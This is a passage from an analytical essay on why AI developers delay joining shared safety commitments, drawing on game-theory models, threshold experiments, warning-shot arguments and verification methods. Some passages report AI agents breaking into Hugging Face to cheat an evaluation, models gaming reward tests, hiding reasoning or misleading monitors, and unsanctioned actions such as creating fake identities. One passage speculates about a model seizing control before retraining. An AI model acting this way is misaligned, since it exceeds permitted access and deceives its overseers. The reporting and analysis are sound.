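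The problem is worse in a larger group. In a group of ten, for example, each developer might lower *s* by 0.05 if it waits. When all ten are waiting, one developer's delay makes it lose 0.12 and makes the other nine lose 1.08 in total. The developer has little reason to consider the others' loss.

### Free-riding is a different motive

Every developer in these examples joins once it knows that the danger is real and an agreement is still possible, but a free-rider stays out even then. Suppose nine of ten developers restrain themselves, and this already gives the tenth 9 of the 10 units of protection. Joining would give it 1 more unit but require it to give up the equivalent of 2, so it stays out even if it is certain of the danger. Better evidence can bring in a developer that is waiting to learn, but a free-rider joins only if staying out becomes less attractive.

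A company that says it is waiting for evidence could have either motive. We can't tell which from its behavior before a warning, but its behavior afterwards is a little more informative. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors on September 13, 2026, and wanted mechanisms that made the proposal "more than just talk", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He did not sign the Accord 16 days later. He may have been free-riding, but he had also objected to a handful of entities controlling the field, so he may have disliked the arrangement itself.

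### Learning from a rival's release

A developer can also learn by watching a rival take a risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyze this in a mathematical model of two companies that each decide when to release an AI system. They derive their results from assumptions about profits and risks, not from data on real developers. The model works as follows:

- There are two periods, and each company releases in the first, in the second or never.
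- Each system is unsafe with the same known probability. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and its maker pays some of the damage. The maker can then withdraw it, which prevents further harm.
- The two risks are correlated, because developers build on similar methods. One company's accident, or its clean record, is therefore evidence about the other's system.
- A company that holds back in the first period can run a private *beta test*. The test catches an unsafe system with some probability and never condemns a safe one.
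- A safe system earns 1 per period if it is alone on the market. Two companies that enter together split the market equally. If one enters first with a safe system, it keeps more than half when the other arrives.

The paper focuses on cases where an immediate release loses money on average in the first period. In these cases, if a catastrophe costs the company as much as one period's profit, the system is more likely to be unsafe than safe. Choi and colleagues then compare what the companies do with what would maximize their combined profit.

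#### Releasing too early

Companies release too early when tests are good and the first to enter the market gains a lot. If a test were perfect, nobody would learn anything from an early release that the test wouldn't have shown, so two competing companies would earn the most in total if both waited. But a company that waits risks letting the other enter first.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the first company to enter keeps 80% of the market, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and a catastrophe costs a company one period's profit. The two periods count equally.

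| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Expected first-period loss, releasing alone | Loss per company if both release | Gain from not being second | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.135 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Each releases early only if it expects the other to |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 | Both wait |

In the top row, the gain exceeds the loss whatever the rival does, which leads to what Choi and colleagues call a *race to the bottom*. In the middle row, a company would lose by releasing alone or by waiting while its rival released, so both may wait or both may race, as in the assurance game. Choi and colleagues attribute the race in this case to "fear of missing out".

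Similar technology makes the race more likely. It correlates the companies' risks, which makes it more likely that both systems are safe, and a lead is worth more if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. If the risks in the top row were independent, the chance that both systems were safe would fall from 45% to about 20%, and the gain would fall from 0.135 to 0.06. Each company would then release early only if it expected the other to do so.

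#### Holding back to watch

The opposite happens when tests are weaker, the risks are similar and being first matters less. A rival's release then reveals something that a company's own tests might miss. Suppose the test catches three-quarters of unsafe systems, the first to enter keeps 60% of the market, and the systems share a 60% chance of being unsafe. The paper's formulas give these expected profits over both periods:

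| First period | Profit of each company |
|---|---|
| Both release | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| One releases, the other watches | 0.04 and 0.16 |
| Neither releases | 0.07 and 0.07 |

A company that releases alone bears the whole cost of the experiment, while its rival learns the result for free. Each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases, and together they earn 0.14 instead of 0.20. Choi and colleagues call this *insufficient entry*. It can also occur when the risks are unrelated, because a company may wait in the hope that its rival's system will fail and leave it the whole market.

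Entry is too low only by the measure of the companies' combined profit. The paper finds that if a catastrophe would do society very great harm and both periods matter about equally, society is best off when neither company releases early. In that case, a company that selfishly waits for its rival to experiment may be doing what the public would want.

#### How the outcome shifts as danger rises

In the general case, as the systems become more likely to be unsafe, the main distortion changes from releasing too early to holding back too much. With an 80% share for the first to enter and the same assumptions about cost and timing, races can occur when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50% and about 62%. Between about 62% and 73%, the companies may hold back more than is good for them jointly. Above about 73%, both wait, as they would if they could coordinate. Whether each distortion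 occurs within its range also depends on the quality of the tests and how closely the risks are related. The ranges assume that when two outcomes are possible, the companies settle on the one that is better for both. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause races in the middle range too.

### From release dates to agreements

The model is about when companies release products and doesn't include agreements, so applying it to shared commitments takes some interpretation. Waiting to release an AI model shows restraint, but a company that waits to join a commitment is usually keeping its freedom to release.

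The comparison with combined profit carries over best, because it shows what the two companies would choose if they could hold each other to release dates. If both are racing, each would gain from an enforceable agreement to delay release. If each releases only for fear that the other will, believable assurances might be enough. If the danger is so high that both wait anyway, an agreement adds nothing for them. A release agreement may therefore help the companies most when the danger is moderate, which is also when they can more easily convince themselves that their own system is safe.

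The model's account of correlated risks also applies to AI developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe ones had occurred across the industry. His company, Anthropic, was learning from a rival's accident. A company can also learn from a rival that joins first. Anthropic's negotiations with METR gave other developers some idea of what admitting outside evaluators would involve, without their having to do that work themselves.

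But a commitment to hold back systems can reduce the evidence that a waiting developer wants. In the model, unless the test is perfect, only a release reveals for certain whether a system is safe. If all the signatories keep their systems off the market, everyone has to rely on testing. A developer that refuses to join until it has seen clear harm might wait a very long time because the others are careful.

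The model assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm, which is its largest departure from the worst fears about AI. Choi and colleagues point out that if withdrawal were impossible, an early release would have no value as an experiment. The model also treats the companies as identical and leaves out how much they spend on safety. It is therefore more informative about ordinary product races, in which companies survive accidents, than about a system that nobody can shut down.

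### The lead that joining puts at risk

When releasing first brings an advantage, a developer loses more from any commitment that delays a release. Besides the difficulty of switching and the scarce resources that Askell and colleagues described, Choi and colleagues list several sources of this advantage. More users supply more data for improving the model, which attracts more users. A better internal model helps its developer build the next one faster. The cost of training frontier models is also rising so quickly that the market may support fewer companies. These mechanisms may be weaker than they sound. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage is smaller when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping.

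A common slowdown would preserve the leader's place, so a company that hopes to overtake the leader has more reason to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. We can therefore infer little from his willingness to slow down about what a company in third place would accept.

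A leader may still have an unselfish reason to delay. Amodei argues that a careful company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, because they copy what attracts its staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. A company that believes being ahead gives it this influence has a safety argument for protecting its lead, and therefore for putting off any commitment that endangers that lead. Every developer that considers itself the most responsible could use the same argument, though they can't all be the most responsible.

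### The case against acting in 2023

The best argument for waiting is that people who write rules before they understand a danger may target the wrong one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a version of this objection to state and federal bills that treat AI as a static, uniform technology. The bills' definitions may not cover future models, which will probably differ in ability and reliability.

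OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 is a favorite example. The company worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. The Blaze's opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that the model now looks primitive and that Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time. The incidents that alarmed developers in 2026 involved agents breaking into other companies' systems, and a 2019 rule against fake text would have done little to prevent them. But a single warning that now looks excessive is weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI had also acted alone and could reverse its decision, so the mistake, if it was one, did little harm.

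Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is stronger. He asks what developers would have done with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This argument differs from option value in the usual sense. Amodei is saying that restraint in 2023 would have achieved less, as well as that developers knew too little about the danger. In the worked example, suppose joining early saves the developer 4 instead of 10 because there is little to study. Joining now is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8, so the developer should stay out even if no later agreement is possible.

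Amodei's point is plausible for research that needs advanced models, but not for all safety work. Choi and colleagues describe the goal of the 2023 open letter as developing and implementing shared safety protocols, which answers his question. Developers could have worked on audits, incident reports and terms for outside access while studying fairly weak models. His argument also doesn't explain why the companies kept going. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, attributes it to fierce competition, disappointing returns on investment and China's progress. A company under those pressures would have kept going whether or not a pause was premature.

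### Institutions take time to build

The main argument against waiting is that an agreement needs people and rules that take time to produce. Amodei himself made this point in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He warned that AI could be transformed in the several years that Congress can take to act, and called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). By September, he wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation was under way, because passing laws takes time (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

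Voluntary agreements are slow too, as the long wait for the Seoul signatories' safety policies showed. If the institutions take three years to build, developers who wait for proof of danger need that proof at least three years before the catastrophe. Faster AI development would shorten the time between the two.

Amodei's two views are compatible if we separate restraint from preparation. A training pause may have been premature in 2023 even though it was already time to train evaluators and draft common standards. In the worked example, suppose that spending 0.3 on preparation raises *s* from 0.4 to 0.7. Preparing and then waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 = 1.38, more than joining now (1.0) or waiting unprepared (0.96). This gain depends on the preparation actually raising *s* and on somebody funding it, and each developer would prefer that a rival provide the funding.

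Some critics think preparation is no longer enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, which has been working on plans for pacing AI. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The pause is meant to keep a choice open, much like leaving the land undeveloped in Arrow and Fisher's problem.

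Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks it probably requires an international deal. If he is right, an agreement reached only after an unmistakable warning would probably come too late, and developers would have to accept restraint while they could still reasonably doubt that they needed it.

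## Why a warning of danger may not bring rivals together

A developer that waits is relying on a warning to come in time, and on rivals to believe it and then act on it together. The worked example combined these steps into one probability, *s*, but each can fail for its own reasons.

### Who sees the danger first

Developers usually see a new danger before anyone else, because they use their models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this head start in its model of two racing firms by letting a rival observe a firm's internal progress only after a delay. The paper also assumes that a system creates no risk until it is deployed, which is optimistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Some AI models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used "Model 2", which it had no plans to release,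 for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes two main worries. Reinforcement learning can teach models to game the tests that reward them, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give human monitors misleading explanations. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

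An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, according to IBTimes UK (2026). OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. These replies don't contradict the employees, but a rival can't judge from them how serious the problem is. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people may not be typical of either company's staff.

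Government testers see some of the risks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

If models can hide their reasoning, even the developer may not see a warning. In the most pessimistic view, an AI capable of taking control would hide its aims until it could succeed, so clear evidence would come too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to expect an earlier sign. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its current goals might make a clumsy attempt to take control while it still can. Models are also very good at some tasks and weak at others, which makes a failed attempt more plausible.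 The July break-in was a partial failure of roughly this kind, although the agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, not to seize power.

### Whether rivals believe the warning

A company has reason to doubt a competitor's warning, because the competitor gains if everyone else slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this suspicion by modeling two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper derives its results mathematically and doesn't measure how real labs behave.

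One result is a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In the model, labs fear losing their position in the race, so they wait for too high a level of risk before they act. Even a compelling warning can then fail to trigger joint action.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how such a trap can work. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 2 and saves it 10 if the danger is real. A lab that does the project while its rival races also loses market position worth 4. If the rival does the project too, it is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 20%. If the rival races, it is worthwhile only above 60%. Between 20% and 60%, each lab does best by matching its rival. A warning that raises the probability from 10% to 50% therefore changes nothing if both labs start out racing, although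 each would gain 3 if both did the project.

A two-firm model quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) has a similar range of outcomes. When the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to ruin. When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to ruin.

The ICML paper's other main result is about *selective disclosure*, or showing a rival only the evidence that makes a danger look worse. A lab might do this with good intentions, to get a slow-moving rival to act. But the rival knows the lab can choose what to show, so it discounts whatever the lab shows it, including honest warnings.

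This discount can be large. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the rival starts with a 30% belief that a model is dangerous, and that a test gives an alarming result for half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. If the lab ran one test and it was alarming, the rival should raise its belief to 68%. If the lab ran ten independent tests and showed only an alarming one, the rival should raise its belief to just 40%, because ten tests of a safe model will produce at least one false alarm about two times in three. A rival that thinks the two cases equally likely before it sees the warning ends up at 46%. If it also suspects that the lab will keep racing, it needs 60% before it acts. So it would act on the warning if it knew the lab had run only one test, but it ignores the same warning when it can't tell how many tests the lab ran.

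The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves, because a lab gains little by exaggerating if its competitor will soon be able to run the same test. A lab that is far ahead may be the first to see a danger, but its warning may also be the hardest to believe because rivals have no comparable model on which to check it. The paper also examines whether labs could manipulate current warning systems to their advantage. It offers a simplified method for scoring warnings, based on a published *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) for AI models that might secretly pursue their own aims.

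In April 2026, Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model publicly until it had safeguards against the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI was finalizing a similar model and planned to offer it only to a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The two rivals restricted access at about the same time without a public disaster or an agreement. This fits the point about verification, since OpenAI had a comparable model of its own and so may not have needed to take Anthropic's word for the danger. Restricting a release is also much easier than stopping training, because the company can keep using the model.

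In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, since they were judging different models. But OpenAI's warning about Astra did not persuade Anthropic that it needed to pause.

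People outside the companies also often distrust whoever gives the warning, as Trump did when he spoke of a "hoax" and Sacks did when he alleged regulatory capture. Employees who speak against their employer's commercial interest may be easier to believe than its chief executive, but they can rarely publish the evidence.

### What groups do when they believe it

Laboratory experiments on collective danger remove both obstacles, because the experimenter tells every player the same true facts. Nobody has private evidence or reason to suspect a trick, yet groups still often fail to protect themselves.

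*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game on which much of this work builds. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, a player can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their savings with a probability they know in advance. An equal share is €20, half of what each player starts with. Players contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups still narrowly missed the target, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* recounts. Falling just short is the worst outcome, because players lose their contributions and may also lose their savings.

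In Milinski's game, players know how much their group must contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they don't. In the experiment, 400 students played once, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

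When the threshold is exactly 150, a fair share is 15 chips and costs €6. If the other nine players have bought their 135, the tenth avoids a €15 loss by buying the last 15. Nobody wants to be the one who ruins the effort, so this is an assurance game. Eight of ten groups succeeded, and in each of the two that failed, one player fell far short of a pledge.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. One more €1 chip reduced the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the ordinary payment, the chip returned €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, which made this a prisoner's dilemma. Nine of ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance but failed. These students pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, but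 their groups bought only 77 chips on average, compared with 151 in the groups that knew it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not cause the same harm. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. If this carries over to AI, a warning that a catastrophe would be even worse than people thought may change little. Developers would need to know how far they can go before a catastrophe happens, and they learned almost nothing about that from the July break-in.

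In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how narrow the uncertainty has to be. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the ordinary payment. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, each chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/*R*, so buying pays only when *R* is no more than about 15.8. The results, from 500 students, changed sharply around that value.

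| Possible threshold | Reduction in the buyer's expected loss per extra chip | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Depends on what others buy | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

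The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a second confirmation. Promises also became less reliable as the uncertainty grew. A declaration that everyone would slow down together may therefore be weak evidence of what those making it will do if they disagree about where the danger begins.

A real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with 240 people in groups of six. They used ten rounds, as Milinski had, and told most groups that the target could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of those groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

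The wide warning did not noticeably help. The narrow one raised contributions in the second half of the game. Groups that got it had, on average, a 61% probability of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that got no warning and 90% for groups that knew the target throughout. The difference between 61% and 42% could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after the narrow warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. Two more dollars per player would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

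AI developers may face a harder problem than a threshold with a known range, because nobody can give reliable odds for where the danger begins. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better when members showed early on that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

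#### When the deadline is uncertain

Players also may not know how much time they have. In theory, a known deadline encourages delay, since each player can wait to see what the others give. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues varied the deadline in a game like Milinski's with a target of 120 units. Some groups knew there would be ten rounds. For the others, the game still averaged ten rounds but could end after any round from the eighth on in some groups and from the sixth on in the rest.

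Players who didn't know the deadline gave more in the early rounds. More than 65% of groups with a fixed deadline reached the target. Groups with a slightly uncertain deadline did about as well, but those with a very uncertain deadline succeeded less often, despite giving more early on. More players gave either much more or much less than a fair share. In the successful groups, players tended to match what the others had given in the previous round.

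This partly contradicts the simple case for waiting. Not knowing when a disaster might come can push people to act early, while not knowing how much restraint is enough encourages them to hold back. Developers face both kinds of uncertainty, but these experiments tested them separately.

A warning that makes a danger seem moderately likely may also put rivals where cooperation is hardest. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which nobody contributes to averting a danger when the risk is low, while high risk favors sufficient contributions. Groups struggle most at intermediate risk, where being able to contribute over several rounds matters a great deal.

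#### Students and AI companies

The students had little at stake. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose money overall, while an AI company could lose its business and harm people who had no part in its decision. The students were also equals, and a student who contributed nothing saved at most €11 and gained no lasting advantage over the others. A developer that continues its work while its rivals stop might win the whole market. In these respects, the experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be for AI companies.

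In other respects, the experiments may make cooperation look harder than it is for AI developers. The students were anonymous and in some games played only once, whereas the leading developers are few, know each other and interact repeatedly. Governments can punish developers, and employees can protest or leave. But students in the uncertain games gave far more than zero, the amount predicted for self-interested players, and a company that answers to shareholders may be less generous. The results are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can break up cooperation among people who believe in the danger, but the 10% and 30% figures don't apply directly to AI.

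The prize for winning could lead rivals to respond to a warning by racing faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which a limited disaster makes the players think that advanced AI is more dangerous but leaves them under nearly the same pressure to deploy first. If each trusts its own system more than its rival's, the disaster speeds up the race, because letting the rival win now looks even worse. A disaster slows the race only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading regulators to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The result is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing.

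The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument in September 2026. He said "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone who reasons this way can accept the warnings about AI and still refuse to slow down.

### Whether rivals learn from damage

Actual damage might persuade rivals if warnings are too vague. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that this happens with many environmental problems but not with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in most kinds of intellectual work. Countries that overfish face a prisoner's dilemma at first. It gradually becomes an assurance game, because cheating brings in less as the fish disappear and countries that meet year after year can punish those that cheat.

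The essay finds none of this in AI. Using a capable model doesn't wear it out, and the leader's advantage may grow. The race may be close to a single round, with no later chance to retaliate. A rival can't easily see another company's lead, its safety failures or its internal culture.

The essay's account of the environment is too optimistic, though. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that nobody can observe fish stocks directly, and that catches may give no sign of a coming crash if fishing technology improves or the remaining fish gather together. They also note that countries' pledges under the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord were too small to meet its temperature target. They attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Visible damage may therefore be a poor substitute for enforcement in environmental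 cases too.

The essay may also be too pessimistic about AI, as it partly concedes. Racing alone is attractive only if the winner can control what it builds. Concrete evidence that powerful models escape their makers' control would reduce the value of winning, and could turn the game into an assurance game. The *Strategic Preemption* model leads to the opposite conclusion if each developer believes that control problems mainly affect its rivals. Similar failures at several companies would make that belief harder to hold, and Anthropic and Meta have both reported incidents like OpenAI's. A person familiar with the labs told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in how the labs think about scaling up safely.

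Nuclear weapons are another difficult case for the essay, because states agreed to test bans and a non-proliferation treaty even though the weapons did not become less valuable with use. According to the essay, nuclear powers could retaliate after an attack and detect each other's tests, and they had decades to build institutions. AI developers may have none of these advantages.

A larger disaster would not necessarily be a more effective warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a severe pandemic created with the help of AI. Governments might be too busy managing the outbreak to regulate AI, while AI development continued at nearly the same speed. A small incident would leave governments more time to reach an agreement, but it is easier to dismiss. The accord that followed the July break-in set no limit on the speed of AI development.

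*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, doubts that a shock will suddenly make the world act sensibly. It argues that if a fairly weak AI caused a disaster and people responded by stopping the race, they would probably do so because they had already begun to worry about more powerful systems. By this reasoning, a developer that postpones all preparation until after the first disaster makes it less likely that anyone will respond to it well.

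## How checking compliance affects the decision to join

A developer may believe a warning and be willing to slow down alongside its rivals, yet keep going because it can't tell whether they have slowed down. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A limit on the speed of AI development needs a great deal of verification because most of the relevant work happens inside the company, whereas a promise to publish a safety policy needs almost none because anyone can see whether the policy exists.

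In the assurance game, a developer benefits from being able to check its rival's choice before making its own. Each developer gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will restrain. A expects 1.4 from racing and 1.2 from restraint, so it races. If A could see B's choice first, it would match it and expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the check is worth 0.4 to A. The check also helps B, which can now restrain without fear of doing so alone.

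A less reliable check helps A much less. If it catches a racing rival only half the time, A can expect 1.5, a gain of 0.1. If it catches fewer than one in three racing rivals, A should race even after a clean result. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it could see B holding back, so checks help only if a developer loses more by getting caught than it gains by cheating.

Compliance checks cost money before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and each developer would prefer that a rival pay, as with other preparation. Developers also have reason to delay checks to protect their secrets, because a company that opens its records for a trial check can't take back what outsiders learn, even if nobody signs an agreement.

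### What outsiders can check

The most detailed account of how to check compliance, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), concerns agreements between states. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to examine rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Under its scheme, companies declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work is accurately described and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

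A system of checks is roughly as reliable as its weakest part, because a party that wants to cheat will cheat where detection is least likely. For example, an evaluator who thoroughly examines one training run learns little about whether the company is conducting another elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to check compliance:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in 2025 |
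|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What work a chip has done | Some versions are common, but serious technical and security problems remain |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial repeats of the work | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but needs more research and separate trusted computers |
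| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Simple and familiar; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and activity | Familiar, and possible without consent; hard for third parties to confirm |

Declarations of ownership reveal relatively little. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use are far more sensitive because they include a model's weights, training data and training code. An inspector can use these records to check that the model came from the declared data and amount of computing, partly by repeating a sample of the training.

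*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of inspection that require the other side's consent. Inspectors can visit a data center to establish its size and whether its equipment follows the rules, or visit a chip factory to establish how many chips it makes. They can also inspect a developer through interviews and a review of documents and training records. States can study satellite images, customs data, large payments and power use without permission, but these give a rougher picture. For instance, states can estimate from power use how much computing a site has done, but perhaps only precisely enough to detect large violations.

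The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the hardware methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The costs could include replacing insecure chips and building small computing centers that both sides trust. They recommend funding, pilot programs and deliberate attempts to defeat the proposed systems. Without that work, governments that later want an agreement may have only a few immature options for checking compliance. A developer that waits is relying on the chance of a late agreement, and putting off the checks lowers that chance.

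Confidential computing, a promising technology, lets an inspector run a test on a secret model and receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could still break current versions. Even perfect verification would show only that a developer had followed a rule, and a model trained within an agreed computing limit might still be dangerous.

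Companies in the same country don't need all of this, because they can sign enforceable contracts and their government can demand documents. Their harder problem is finding out what happens inside a known company, which embedded evaluators are meant to do.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He calls admitting them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Tests of a finished model can reveal a dangerous ability, but not whether the company skipped a safeguard during training or how fast it is building the next model.

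The idea has a precedent in banking. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic uses this comparison and admits it is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, the bank doesn't choose them, and there are more of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's six-person team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

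#### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. The company can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. It encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The team keeps its work from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

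Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which provides similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

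#### What OpenAI has put in place

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, each of which has a specific task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A broader study of its monitoring systems still depends on agreement about the scope.
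- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.

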